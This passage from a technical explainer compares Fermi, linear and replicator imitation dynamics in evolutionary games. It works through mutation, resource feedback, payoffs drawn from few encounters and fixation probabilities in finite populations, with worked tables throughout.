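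A description such as "agents imitate with the Fermi probability" is not enough to tell whether these results apply, because they also depend on how the code chooses the role model. If the code draws one person uniformly at random, both equations remove any strategy that a single other strategy dominates. If it samples several people and then picks a strategy, a modeller should first run the simulation with two identical strategies at unequal shares. In a large population the shares should stay constant. If they move steadily towards equality, or the larger share keeps growing, the rule favours one strategy for reasons unrelated to payoffs.

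## Adding mutation or a changing environment

With two strategies, the Fermi equation is the replicator equation with a speed that depends on the current state. If copying is the only process in the model, this speed affects only timing. But if people sometimes pick strategies at random, or payoffs depend on a resource that takes time to grow back, the outcome depends on how fast copying is relative to that second process. The two rules set the speed of copying differently, so they can lead to different outcomes.

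Let F be the rate of change under the replicator equation and s the positive factor that multiplies F in the Fermi equation. Under copying alone, the population rests where sF = 0, which means F = 0. If another process adds a term G, the population rests where sF + G = 0, and s no longer drops out. Masuda's committed cooperators added such a term, which made the outcome depend on β.

### Mutation with two strategies

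If each person switches strategy at random at rate μ, cooperators gain μ(1 − x) and lose μx. This adds the term μ(1 − 2x) to both equations, which pulls the population towards an even split.

Suppose defecting earns 3 more than cooperating in every state. Let μ = 0.1 and β = 2, the value at which the two equations run at the same speed when gaps are small. Cooperators settle at 3.2% of the population under the replicator equation and 9.0% under the Fermi equation. Other gaps give other results:

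| Defectors' advantage | Cooperators, replicator | Cooperators, Fermi (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 23.2% | 23.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 9.0% |
| 30 | 0.3% | 9.0% |

Under the replicator equation, selection removes cooperators at a per-capita rate proportional to the payoff advantage of defecting. Under the Fermi equation, that rate cannot exceed 1, so mutation keeps about 9% of the population cooperating, however large the advantage.

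In the running game, the same mutation rate moves the share of A-users from 25% to 29.8% under the replicator equation and 29.9% under the Fermi equation. The payoff gap there is only about 0.2, so the levelling off of tanh hardly matters. The choice of β still matters, because it sets the speed of copying relative to mutation. At β = 0.2, copying is ten times slower while mutation is as fast as before, so A-users settle at 41.8%.

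A modeller can remove this part of the difference by multiplying the replicator term by β/2 or dividing μ by β/2. Hauert and McAvoy derive a replicator equation with mutation by rescaling time to absorb the selection strength w, which also changes the meaning of μ. If w is 0.2 and people mutate with probability 0.01 per update, μ in the rescaled equation is 0.1.

Mutation can also change the number of rest points. In the stag hunt, the payoff gap in favour of cooperating is 2x − 1. Under the replicator equation with μ = 0.1, the population settles at either 11% or 89% cooperators, depending on where it starts. Under the Fermi equation, there are two stable states only if μ is below β/8. At β = 0.4 this limit is 0.05, so with μ = 0.1 every population ends up at 50% cooperators, which is the threshold between the two outcomes when there is no mutation.

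### When the mutation happens

These examples assume spontaneous mutation, in which anyone can switch at any time. In other models, a mutation is an error in copying: a person who has decided to copy a role model ends up with a different strategy with probability u. For the Fermi rule with two strategies, the equation becomes

dx/dt = (1 − u) x(1 − x) tanh(βΔπ/2) + (u/2)(1 − 2x).

If mutation happens only when people copy, its effective rate is u/2, because people copy in half of all encounters on average. With u = 0.1, β = 2 and defectors earning 3 more than cooperators, cooperators settle at 5.3% of the population, compared with 9.0% if mutation occurs at rate u regardless of copying.

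If payoff stands for the number of offspring, mutations happen at birth, and a population with higher payoffs produces more mutants. The standard replicator-mutator equation for two strategies A and B is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_A − π_B) + u[(1 − x)π_B − xπ_A].

In this equation, the level of the payoffs matters as well as the gap between them. If cooperators always earn 1, defectors always earn 4 and u = 0.1, cooperators settle at 12.8%. Adding 10 to everybody's payoff raises this to 30.5%. *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations* shows that, in general, no individual rule based only on payoff differences leads to this equation. Comparing it with a Fermi model therefore changes both the copying rule and the source of the mutants.

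### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Bladon and colleagues give the most detailed comparison of update rules with mutation. Two players meet for ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. AllC always cooperates, AllD always defects, and tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates first and then repeats the other player's previous move. TFT pays a cost c for having to remember that move. The payoffs are totals over the ten rounds:

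| Your strategy | Against AllC | Against AllD | Against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| AllD | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| TFT | 30 − c | 9.1 − c | 30 − c |

With c = 0.8 and no mutation, the three strategies earn the same when 38% of people use AllC, 10% use AllD and 53% use TFT. This mixture is unstable. TFT drives out AllD, AllC then replaces TFT because AllC avoids TFT's cost, and AllD then exploits AllC.

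Mutation can stabilise the mixture by constantly pulling the population towards equal shares. Bladon and colleagues ask how much mutation this takes under four rules, all with copying errors at rate u. They find the same order for every cost: the Fermi process needs the most, followed by local update, a linear version of the Moran process and the Moran process itself. The Moran process has the same rest points and local stability as the standard replicator-mutator equation, for which they report a threshold of about 0.0016 at c = 0.8. Solving their equations for the other rules gives the rest of this table:

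| Rule | How the copying probability depends on payoff | Selection speed near the mixture | Mixture stable if u is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moran | proportional to the role model's payoff divided by the population average | 1/54 | 0.0016 |
| Linear Moran | straight line in the role model's payoff minus the average | 1/40 | 0.0023 |
| Local update | straight line in the payoff gap | 1/21 | 0.0044 |
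| Fermi | S-curve in the payoff gap, β = 1 | 1/2 | 0.041 |

The selection speed is the per-head growth rate that one unit of payoff above the average produces. Dividing each threshold by this speed gives roughly the same number for all four rules. A rule that selects ten times as fast therefore needs about ten times as much mutation to offset it.

Attaching mutation to copying explains almost none of the gap between the Fermi process and local update, because both rules attach it in the same way. In the general equation for the two rules, the selection term is multiplied by 1 − 3u/2 and the mutation term has rate u/2. At the Fermi threshold, the factor 1 − 3u/2 slows selection by only 6%, while the two rules' selection speeds differ by a factor of 10. Attaching mutation to copying does roughly double the threshold for both rules. With spontaneous mutation, the mixture would become stable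 at a mutation rate of about 0.022 under the Fermi rule and 0.0022 under local update.

The Fermi process ranks highest mainly because of the chosen β. The largest payoff gap in the game is 20.8, so at β = 1 the product of β and the gap is about ten times what the laboratory experiments found. At β = 0.096 the Fermi process would select as fast as local update and have nearly the same threshold. At β below about 0.037 it would need less mutation than the Moran process. The ranking is correct for the model that Bladon and colleagues study, but it is weak evidence about S-curves in general.

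#### Steady mixture or cycle

When the mutation rate u lies between two rules' thresholds, those rules predict different kinds of behaviour. Just below u = 0.041, the Fermi population follows a limit cycle, while the mixture is stable under the other three rules. Further below a rule's threshold, Bladon and colleagues sometimes found no limit cycle numerically, and the population then ends up almost entirely defecting. When mutation is rare enough, some populations that start close to this state also end up there, even if a cycle or a stable mixture exists.

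Limit cycles in this game can also arise under the replicator equation. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, analyse the same three strategies in the infinitely repeated game. They find that mutation in any one of the six possible directions, such as from TFT to AllC, is enough to create a limit cycle. Depending on the mutation rate and the cost of TFT, the population can end up defecting, cycling or at a stable mixture. The boundaries between these outcomes depend on the balance of mutation and selection, so changing the copying rule moves them.

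Yang and colleagues use a rock-paper-scissors game in which a win has payoff 1 and a loss has payoff −(1 + b), where b is positive, and people switch to each of the other two strategies at rate μ. Under the replicator equation, equal shares are stable if μ is above b/18, and the population approaches a limit cycle if μ is lower. This threshold dates to *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations* (2009). All payoff gaps are zero at equal shares, so the Fermi equation there is exactly the replicator equation at speed β/2, and its threshold is βb/36.

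If a loss has a payoff of −1.5, the replicator threshold is 0.028. The largest payoff gap in this game is 2.5, so the laboratory estimates correspond to a β between about 0.6 and 0.8 and a Fermi threshold between 0.008 and 0.011. At μ = 0.02, the replicator equation predicts a permanent cycle, while the Fermi equation predicts a stable mixture. For β above 2, the Fermi threshold is higher than the replicator threshold, so at β = 5 and μ = 0.04 only the Fermi population cycles.

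### A game coupled to a resource

A changing environment can matter even if people only ever copy one another. Suppose that cooperating pays better when more people cooperate, that cooperators restore a shared resource, and that cooperating pays less when the resource is abundant. Let n be the level of the resource, from 0 to 1, and let

Δπ = 0.6 + 0.8x − 2n and dn/dt = 0.1(x − n).

The resource drifts towards the share of cooperators at a rate of 0.1. Everything is at rest when x = n = 0.5. Let X and N be small deviations of x and n from that state. Keeping only terms proportional to them gives

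dX/dt = σ(0.2X − 0.5N)

dN/dt = 0.1X − 0.1N,

where σ is 1 for the replicator equation and β/2 for the Fermi equation. The term 0.2X makes cooperation self-reinforcing, because extra cooperators make cooperating more attractive. The term −0.1N is the resource's damping, its tendency to return to its normal level.

The rest point is stable if two conditions hold. First, the negative feedback between strategies and resource must outweigh the product of self-reinforcement and damping. This holds because 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 is larger than 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and σ cancels from the comparison. Second, the damping must exceed the self-reinforcement, which requires 0.2σ < 0.1, or σ < 0.5. σ doesn't cancel here because it speeds up the strategies but not the resource.

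Under the replicator equation, the self-reinforcement is 0.2, above the threshold of 0.1. Deviations therefore grow as they circle the rest point about once every 38 units of time, and the population ends up on a closed loop. Under the Fermi equation with β = 0.8, the self-reinforcement is only 0.08, and deviations shrink by 44% over each loop of about 58 units. In this model, every population that starts with both strategies in use settles at the rest point if β is below 1, and none stays there after a disturbance if β is above 1. The largest payoff gap is 1.4, so the laboratory estimates correspond to a β between about 1.1 and 1.4, just above the threshold, where the rest point is unstable under the Fermi equation too.

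More generally, if self-reinforcement a and damping d are both positive and the negative feedback is strong enough, the Fermi rest point is stable when β is below 2d/a. Mutation adds to the damping. In the example, spontaneous mutation at a rate of 0.06 would stabilise the replicator equation too, without moving the rest point. *Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2022) studies replicator dynamics with both mutation and environmental feedback.

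If the resource adjusts much faster than people do, n stays close to x, and the payoff gap becomes 0.6 − 1.2x. The model then has only one variable, so the earlier two-strategy proof applies. *Resonant Amplification of Demographic Noise in Stochastic Common-Pool Resource Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar condition in a shared-resource model, where the strategies follow a standard replicator equation only once the resource has reached equilibrium.

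Studies that vary the speeds support this account. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics with environmental feedback* (2020), a review, describes models of renewable resources whose behaviour depends strongly on the relative timescales. In *Different Environment Feedback in Fast-slow Eco-evolutionary Dynamics* (2021), limit cycles can appear when strategies and resource change at sufficiently different speeds. *Oscillatory Regimes in a Game-Theoretic Model for Mosquito Population Dynamics under Breeding* (2026) couples decisions about controlling breeding sites to the number of mosquitoes, and a change in the imitation rate alone can start oscillations. Switching such a model from the replicator equation to the Fermi rule multiplies the imitation rate by β/2 near the rest point.

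#### Models without damping

Many models of games with environmental feedback use a resource equation of the form

dn/dt = εn(1 − n)[(1 + θ)x − 1],

where ε sets the speed of the resource and θ is how strongly cooperators restore it relative to how strongly defectors degrade it. At the interior rest point the bracket is zero whatever the value of n, so the resource has no damping of its own. The stability condition then depends only on the sign of the self-reinforcement, which no positive speed can change. This is why the choice of imitation function leaves local stability alone in *General non-linear imitation leads to limit cycles in eco-evolutionary dynamics*. The relative speed of the resource likewise has no effect on stability in the single-population model summarised in *Two competing populations with a common environmental resource* (2024).

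The shape of tanh can still change what happens far from the rest point. In one of the examples in *General non-linear imitation*, cooperators lead when the resource is depleted, by 2 if nearly everyone defects and by 1 if nearly everyone cooperates. Defectors lead when it is abundant, by 8 and by 3 respectively. The rest point is unstable under both rules. What differs is the boundary cycle, which here runs through four extreme states: everyone cooperating or defecting, with the resource full or exhausted. It repels the population if

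tanh(β · 2/2) × tanh(β · 3/2) exceeds tanh(β · 8/2) × tanh(β · 1/2).

In the replicator version of the test, 2 × 3 = 6 is less than 8 × 1 = 8, so the boundary cycle attracts, and the swings between abundance and ruin get ever closer to the extremes. Under the Fermi rule the large lead of 8 counts for less, and above β ≈ 0.31 the boundary cycle repels. The population then settles on a limit cycle that stays away from the extremes. Cooperation averages 50% over this cycle, the same as at the rest point, so the average alone does not reveal the oscillations.

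Even this effect can fail to appear in a symmetric model. Stella and Bauso let the prisoner's dilemma turn into its mirror image as the resource runs out, and find closed loops around the rest point under both the replicator equation and their direct rule. The Fermi equation also gives closed loops, because swapping abundance and scarcity in this model is equivalent to reversing time.

#### Recent comparisons

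*Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2026) derives its stability criteria only for replicator dynamics. A modeller who applies them to a Fermi population needs to multiply every strategy term by β/2 if the resource has damping at the rest point.

*Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (2025) simulates a rock-paper-scissors game in which a loss lowers payoff by more than a win raises it. It finds that random changes in the environment can create a stable limit cycle, so that all three strategies survive. It also finds that a replicator equation derived for weak selection predicts the number of equilibria correctly, and their positions fairly well, even when selection is strong.

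*SIS Epidemic Containment under Game-theoretic Rational Learning* (2026) models people deciding whether to take precautions while an infection spreads. Under the logit rule, when the rationality parameter is below a threshold, the model settles with half the population taking precautions and 20% infected. Under replicator dynamics it oscillates, with on average about 39% taking precautions and 27% infected. The logit result doesn't show that a Fermi population would settle, because the logit equation contains the term −x, which damps every deviation in the strategies, and the Fermi equation does not. A Fermi population can become stable here only through the speed of copying relative to the epidemic.

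## When payoffs come from only a few encounters

The two rules agree in two-strategy games only if people compare average payoffs, as if everyone had met a representative sample of the population before deciding whom to copy. In many simulations, each person instead plays one game and compares the result with that of one other person. The linear rule still leads to the replicator equation in that case, but the Fermi rule leads to a different equilibrium, even with two strategies and an infinite population.

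### Averaging the response instead of the payoff

In the running game, A always earns 1. A person using B earns 4 after meeting an A-user, which happens with probability x, and 0 after meeting another B-user. The payoff gap in favour of A is therefore −3 with probability x and 1 with probability 1 − x. Each gap contributes its own tanh to the flow between strategies:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(1 − x) tanh(β/2) − x tanh(3β/2)].

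The bracket is the average of tanh over the possible outcomes, whereas the Fermi equation derived earlier uses the tanh of the average gap, 1 − 4x. For a straight-line response the two are the same, since (1 − x) × 1 − x × 3 = 1 − 4x. For tanh they differ, and the bracket is zero at

x = tanh(β/2) / (tanh(β/2) + tanh(3β/2)).

| β | Share using A at the rest point | Average payoff of B there |
|---|---|---|
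| close to 0 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 1.11 |
| 1 | 34% | 1.35 |
| 2 | 43% | 1.73 |
| very large | 50% | 2.00 |

At β = 2, B doesn't spread even though B-users earn 73% more than A-users on average. B-users occasionally win 4 and earn nothing the rest of the time. An A-user who sees a win of 4 is almost certain to switch, so a larger win could hardly make switching more likely. B's losses are smaller but more frequent, and each one still makes a B-user likely to switch to A.

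In a population of 10,000 at the old rest point of 25% A-users, with β = 2, about 469 A-users compare payoffs with a B-user who has just earned 4 in one unit of time, and as many B-users who earned 4 compare payoffs with an A-user. The net flow from A to B is 466 people. About 1,406 B-users who earned nothing compare payoffs with an A-user, and as many A-users compare payoffs with them, so a net 1,071 people move from B to A. A therefore gains 605 people even though the average payoffs are equal. Under the one-sided linear rule, a payoff gap of 3 makes people switch with probability 1 and a gap of 1 with probability 1/3, so 469 people move each way.

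Woelfing and Traulsen (2009), in *Stochastic sampling of interaction partners versus deterministic payoff assignment*, prove that payoffs from single encounters and from encounters with the whole population are equivalent under weak selection, and find that they differ under strong selection. In the running game, the rest point shifts by about β²/8 when β is small, or a tenth of a percentage point at β = 0.1. The laboratory estimates correspond to a β between 0.5 and 0.65 in this game, which puts the rest point between 28% and 29%.

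When β is very large, only the order of the payoffs matters. *Mean Dynamics*, a chapter of the online textbook on agent-based models, gives equations for this "imitate if better" rule with both single-encounter and average payoffs. In the running game with single encounters, the equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x), so half the population uses A at the stable equilibrium. This would remain true if B's win paid 400 or 1.01 instead of 4. With average payoffs, the share of A would be 0.25% if the win paid 400 and 99% if it paid 1.01.

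### Why the linear rule is immune

Fontanari proves that the linear rule leads to the replicator equation even when people compare the results of single games. Each of M people plays one game against a random opponent. With two strategies, there are four kinds of people, because a person using either strategy can have met an opponent using either one. The program then draws a focal person and a role model and applies the one-sided linear rule to their two results.

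Fontanari lists ten ways in which a given person can be using A after this event. In one, somebody else was the focal person. In another, the person was focal but looked at a fellow A-user. The other eight cover the four possible pairs of payoffs between an A-user and a B-user, once for a person who keeps A and once for a person who switches to it. Adding up the ten probabilities and letting M grow, so that probabilities turn into population shares, gives

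dx/dt = (1/Δπ_max) Σ p_u q_v (u − v).

Here p_u is the share of the population that uses A and has just earned u, and q_v is the share that uses B and has just earned v. The sum runs over all pairs of payoffs, even though players copy only better results, because the inflow to A covers the pairs in which A did better and the outflow covers the others.

The last step works because u − v is linear, so the sum splits into two parts. In the first, the q_v add up to 1 − x and the p_u u add up to xπ_A, where π_A is A's average payoff, which gives x(1 − x)π_A. The second is likewise x(1 − x)π_B. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by Δπ_max gives x(1 − x)(π_A − π_B)/Δπ_max, which is the replicator equation multiplied by a constant. The argument holds for any number of possible payoffs, so it also covers games played in random groups.

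If a nonlinear function such as the Fermi function replaces u − v, the sum doesn't separate into a term in u and a term in v, and Fontanari remarks that the replicator equation can't be recovered. Only the net response, g(Δπ) − g(−Δπ), has to be linear, which is why the one-sided rule does recover it.

*Mean Dynamics* finds the same immunity in the rule mentioned earlier that uses only the role model's payoff, and in a rule where the probability of copying decreases linearly with one's own payoff.

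Nicole, Sollich and Galla (2018), in *Stochastic evolution in populations of ideas*, describe a version that also works in finite populations. They draw three individuals, a potential copier, a role model and an adversary, and the first two each play against the adversary. Under the linear rule, averaging over the choice of adversary gives exactly the same switching probabilities as average payoffs do, so a simulation that plays two games per event has the same statistics as one that computes everyone's average payoff. Average payoffs are usually justified by assuming that people play many games between updates, and Nicole and colleagues point out that the linear rule doesn't need this assumption. The assumption does matter for other models. Roca and colleagues review cases in which selection and play proceed at a similar pace, and individuals that would be less fit under the replicator equation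 survive or even predominate.

### What changes in other games

In the running game it makes no difference whether the two people being compared met the same opponent, because A earns 1 against anybody. In most games it does matter under the Fermi rule. The snowdrift game from the introduction has three different rest points at β = 1:

| Payoffs that people compare | Share of cooperators at rest |
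|---|---|
| Averages over the population | 33.3% |
| One game each, against the same opponent | 37.8% |
| One game each, against separate opponents | 42.6% |

The linear rule gives 33.3% in all three cases. A paper that reports only "Fermi updating with β = 1" doesn't give readers enough information to tell which of these numbers to expect.

Basing payoffs on a single encounter does not change which strategy can invade. When nearly everyone uses the same strategy, nearly everyone meets the same kind of opponent, so payoffs hardly vary and the average of tanh almost equals the tanh of the average. The snowdrift game therefore keeps a stable mixture at every β above 0, and the stag hunt keeps two stable outcomes with a threshold between them. The test for whether the boundary cycle in rock-paper-scissors is attracting also stays the same, because it uses only growth rates at the corners.

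Defection still takes over in a prisoner's dilemma. A defector always earns more than a cooperator who met the same kind of opponent, and both groups are equally likely to meet a cooperator. A cooperator who met a cooperator can out-earn a defector who met a defector, but comparisons between a defector who met a cooperator and a cooperator who met a defector are just as common and have a bigger payoff gap. Single encounters can slow the spread of defection, however. Suppose cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 3, β = 2, and the two people being compared each meet a separate opponent once. At 50% cooperators, the net response in favour of defecting is 0.39, compared with 0.76 for average payoffs.

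### Payoff noise as a higher temperature

Random payoffs can also be described as weakening selection. In *Stochastic Payoff Evaluation Increases the Temperature of Selection*, Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2007) study finite populations in which each individual has a random number of interactions, so two individuals with the same strategy can have different payoffs. They find that this randomness lowers the intensity of selection, or equivalently raises the temperature 1/β. They derive a mean-field approximation, which replaces the random payoffs with their average effect, and calculate corrections to it.

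A short calculation with the Fermi rule shows where a higher temperature comes from. Suppose the observed gap is the true average gap plus noise with mean zero and variance s². Near equal payoffs, the response to the true gap has a slope of β/2 without noise. Noise often pushes the observed gap onto the flatter parts of the tanh curve, and for small noise the average slope becomes

(β/2)(1 − β²s²/4).

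The population then behaves as if its selection intensity were β(1 − β²s²/4). If people in the running game average their payoffs over ten encounters, s² is 0.3 near the rest point. At β = 1, the formula then gives an effective intensity of 0.93, and the exact value is 0.94. With a single encounter, s² is 3 and the formula gives 0.25, but the exact value is 0.68, so the formula is no longer usable.

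A single effective temperature also can't explain a shifted rest point. Changing β in the Fermi equation leaves the rest point of the running game at 25%, but single encounters move it to 34% at β = 1. An effective temperature works when the noise is symmetric around the true gap, because overestimates and underestimates then cancel at equal payoffs. In the running game the noise is asymmetric, since B occasionally gains 3 over A but usually loses 1. These no longer cancel at 25% because tanh shrinks the gain proportionally more than the loss.

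Noise can also come from differences in how many games people play. If people add up their payoffs, those who play more games earn more whatever their strategy. Adding 10 to every entry of the payoff matrix then increases the noise, so the Fermi rule is no longer unaffected by adding a constant.

#### Sampling under the logit rule

Small samples also affect direct rules, but differently. *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion* (Osawa, 2026) models people who observe the actions of k random opponents, estimate each strategy's payoff from that sample and choose by the logit rule. When k is large, the population behaves as if it had full information but faced slightly different payoffs. The difference includes a "variance premium" for strategies whose estimated payoffs vary more relative to the alternatives. With two strategies, this premium favours the one that fewer people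 choose.

In the running game with β = 1, A's share under the logit rule is 37.6% with full information, 38.2% if people observe ten opponents and 43.4% if they observe one. The distortion shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of opponents observed. It shrinks faster under the Fermi rule, because payoffs are nearly equal at the rest point and tanh has no curvature at zero. Osawa proves that if people observe a single opponent under the logit rule, the equilibrium is unique and attracts every population in any game. Under the Fermi rule with single encounters, the stag hunt still has two stable outcomes.

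### When the people compared also play each other

One kind of sampling changes the equilibrium under the linear rule too. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (Hauert and Miękisz, 2018) compares two designs in which everyone plays k games and averages the payoffs. If all k partners are random, the linear rule gives the replicator equation for every k. If the copier and the role model play each other and only the other k − 1 partners are random, the equilibrium moves.

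The running game shows why. A B-user who takes part in a comparison with an A-user has always just played an A-user and earned 4 from that game. The two strategies earn the same when

x = 0.25 − 0.75/(k − 1).

With ten games each, A's share falls from 25% to 17%. With four or fewer games each, A dies out. With only one (k = 1), people play only the person they compare themselves with, and B wins every time.

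Hauert and Miękisz find that playing one's competitor always hurts cooperation in the social dilemmas they study. In their snowdrift game, it lowers the share of cooperators by 2r/(k − 1), where r is the ratio of cost to benefit. With k = 4 and r = 0.5, the share falls from 50% to 17%, and cooperation disappears when r is above 0.6. Their simulations with 10,000 individuals match these predictions. In the stag hunt, playing one's competitor raises the threshold for reaching full cooperation.

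This matters for comparisons with models on a grid or network, where players normally copy the neighbours they play against. Compared with the ordinary replicator equation, space reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game when the cost of cooperating is high. Hauert and Miękisz find that space always benefits cooperation if the benchmark also lets competitors play each other.

### How many encounters are enough

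Suppose each person plays k games against random partners before every comparison and uses the average payoff. B's average payoff is 4m/k, where m is the number of A-users among the k partners. The resting share of A-users is the share at which tanh, averaged over the possible values of m, is zero. The last column shows the linear rule when the two people being compared also play each other.

| Encounters per person | Fermi, β = 1 | Fermi, β = 2 | Fermi, β = 10 | Linear, competitors play each other |
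|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.8% | 43.4% | 50.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 28.4% | 29.3% | 0% |
| 3 | 25.9% | 26.6% | 21.4% | 0% |
| 5 | 25.4% | 25.9% | 29.3% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 25.1% | 25.3% | 25.8% | 16.7% |
| Average payoffs | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The rest point comes within one percentage point of 25% with three encounters at β = 1 and with five at β = 2. Once the number of encounters, k, is much larger than β², the shift is about β²/(8k²), so doubling k cuts it to a quarter. When competitors play each other, the shift shrinks only as 1/(k − 1), and getting within one percentage point takes 76 encounters.

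At β = 10, the rest point moves up and down as the number of encounters changes, because people respond mostly to who is ahead and very little to the size of the lead. With three encounters, a B-user needs to meet only one A-user to be ahead, since 4/3 is more than 1. When 25% of people use A, this happens 58% of the time, so A becomes less common. With five encounters, a B-user needs to meet two A-users, which happens only 37% of the time, so A becomes more common.

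These figures assume that players average their payoffs. If the code adds them up instead, ten encounters at β = 1 give the 25.8% in the β = 10 column rather than 25.1%.

When a large simulation settles at a different mixture from the one predicted, replacing the Fermi probability with the linear one helps to find the cause. If the difference disappears, payoffs come from too few encounters for the average-payoff equation to apply, and more encounters should also remove it under the Fermi rule. If the difference persists, the first thing to check is whether the code makes people play against the person they may copy.

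## Comparing the rules in a finite population

The replicator equation assumes an infinite population and has no finite version of its own. Several individual rules, including the three below, lead to it as the population grows, but they behave differently in a finite population. Suppose one newcomer's strategy always earns 2 in a large but finite population where everybody else always earns 1. Under the one-sided linear rule, the newcomer's strategy is certain to take over, because nobody copies a worse strategy. Under the two-sided linear rule, local update, it takes over with probability 0.67 if w = 1/2 and the gap of 1 is the largest possible. If people copy a role model with a probability proportional to the role model's payoff, it takes over with probability 0.50, or 0.08 if everybody earns 10 more.

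The rules can differ in a finite population because the replicator equation keeps only the difference between the rates at which people join and leave a strategy, whereas the strategy's chance of taking over depends on the ratio of those rates. Local update is the natural finite-population counterpart of the equation because, like the Fermi rule, it compares two people's payoffs and has one copy the other with probability 1/2 when the payoffs are equal. Below, "the linear rule" means local update with payoffs measured in units of the largest payoff gap the game allows, so Δπ never exceeds 1 in its formulas.

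### The chance that one newcomer takes over

Let j be the number of people using strategy A in a population of N. The next event raises j by one with probability T⁺ and lowers it by one with probability T⁻. Both contain the chance of drawing one A-user and one B-user, so that chance cancels in the ratio γ = T⁻/T⁺, and only the copying probabilities remain:

Fermi rule: γ = exp(−βΔπ)

linear rule: γ = (1 − wΔπ)/(1 + wΔπ).

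The fixation probability φ_j is the chance that A takes over the whole population when j people use it. Traulsen and Hauert derive it from what can happen in a single event:

φ_j = T⁺φ_{j+1} + T⁻φ_{j−1} + (1 − T⁺ − T⁻)φ_j.

Rearranging gives φ_{j+1} − φ_j = γ_j(φ_j − φ_{j−1}). Each extra A-user therefore adds γ_j times as much to the chance of success as the previous one did. Since φ_0 = 0 and φ_N = 1, all these increments add up to 1, and a single newcomer succeeds with probability

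φ_1 = 1/(1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1γ_2⋯γ_{N−1}).

If the payoffs are equal, every γ is 1 and φ_1 = 1/N. If the payoff gap is nonzero and the same in every state, the sum is a geometric series and φ_1 = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ^N).

The two rules respond equally to small payoff gaps when β = 2w, so the table uses β = 2w and a constant gap. The middle columns give the probability that a newcomer who always earns more takes over the population. For a newcomer who always earns less, the last two columns give how many times more likely a takeover is under the Fermi rule than under the linear rule.

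| βΔπ | Better strategy, Fermi, N = 20 | Better strategy, linear, N = 20 | Worse strategy, Fermi ÷ linear, N = 20 | Worse strategy, Fermi ÷ linear, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.0% | 11.0% | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 39.3% | 40.0% | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 63.2% | 66.7% | 6.2 | 16,000 |

The last row corresponds to a gap of 1 with β = 1 and w = 1/2. A better strategy succeeds about equally often under both rules because the outcome depends mostly on the first few events. Once it has ten users or so, it hardly ever dies out. A worse strategy faces unfavorable odds at every step from one user to N, so a small difference in those odds compounds. The logarithm of the odds is βΔπ + (βΔπ)³/12 + … under the linear rule and exactly βΔπ under the Fermi rule. Over N steps, this difference changes the ratio of the two rules' success probabilities by a factor of about exp(N(βΔπ)³/12). For a worse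 strategy, the two rules stay within 10% of each other only if N(βΔπ)³ is below about 1.1, which for 100 people means a βΔπ below 0.22.

In a population of 20 with βΔπ = 1, the worse strategy takes over about 3.5 times in a billion attempts under the Fermi rule and 0.6 times under the linear rule, so a simulation of ordinary length would not show the difference. The difference matters in models where mutations are so rare that everyone in the population uses the same strategy nearly all the time, because the ratio of the two strategies' fixation probabilities then determines each strategy's long-run share.

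The linear rule also has an upper limit that the Fermi rule lacks. Because w cannot exceed 1, no linear rule matches a Fermi rule when β times the largest gap is more than 2.

### Three dilemmas with 20 players

In a game between pairs with two strategies, the payoff gap changes linearly with the number of cooperators j. Traulsen and colleagues write it as 2uj + 2v, with payoffs summed over everybody else in the population. Under the Fermi rule, the products of γ then become exponentials of a quadratic in j, and replacing their sum by an integral gives a closed formula for the chance that k cooperators take over:

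φ_k = [erf(ξ_k) − erf(ξ_0)] / [erf(ξ_N) − erf(ξ_0)], where ξ_k = √(β/u)(ku + v).

Here erf is the error function, which measures area under a bell curve. If u = 0, the formula becomes (exp(−2βvk) − 1)/(exp(−2βvN) − 1). The error from the integral approximation shrinks as 1/N². The formula holds at every selection intensity, whereas earlier results required weak selection. No equally simple formula exists for the linear rule, because its γ is not an exponential.

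Traulsen and colleagues check the formula against 10,000 simulations per point in populations of only 20 people, playing three games that use the payoffs 1 to 4 in different orders. The prisoner's dilemma is the 20-player game from the discussion of summed payoffs, in which defecting always earns 1 more per encounter. In the stag hunt, cooperating earns 4 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, and defecting earns 3 and 2. In the snowdrift game, cooperating earns 3 and 2, and defecting earns 4 and 1. Their expressions give these chances that cooperation takes over:

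| Game | 5 cooperators, β = 0.01 | 15 cooperators, β = 0.01 | 5 cooperators, β = 0.1 | 15 cooperators, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payoffs, for comparison | 25% | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2.8% | 34% | almost 0 | 0.003% |
| Stag hunt | 16% | 78% | 0.3% | 96% |
| Snowdrift | 27% | 64% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

As β rises, outcomes in the stag hunt get closer to the replicator equation's prediction, which has a sharp threshold at half the population. In a population of 20, the threshold is 11 cooperators because players don't play against themselves. At β = 0.1, the initial number of cooperators almost completely determines the outcome.

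The replicator equation is misleading only for the snowdrift game. It predicts lasting coexistence, but at β = 0.1 defection eventually takes over about 98% of the time, whether the population starts with 5 cooperators or 15. The population first moves to the mixture and stays there long enough for the starting point to stop mattering, until chance drives it to all defectors or all cooperators. Defection usually takes over because the mixture, at 9 cooperators, is slightly closer to 0 than to 20.

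Repeating the snowdrift calculation with the linear rule matched at small gaps gives similar results at β = 0.05. Cooperation takes over from the mixture in 15% of cases under the Fermi rule and 13% under the linear rule. At β = 0.1, the matching w is exactly 1, and cooperation can no longer take over under the linear rule. The last remaining defector leads by the largest gap in the game, and so never copies a cooperator.

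### How long a mixture lasts

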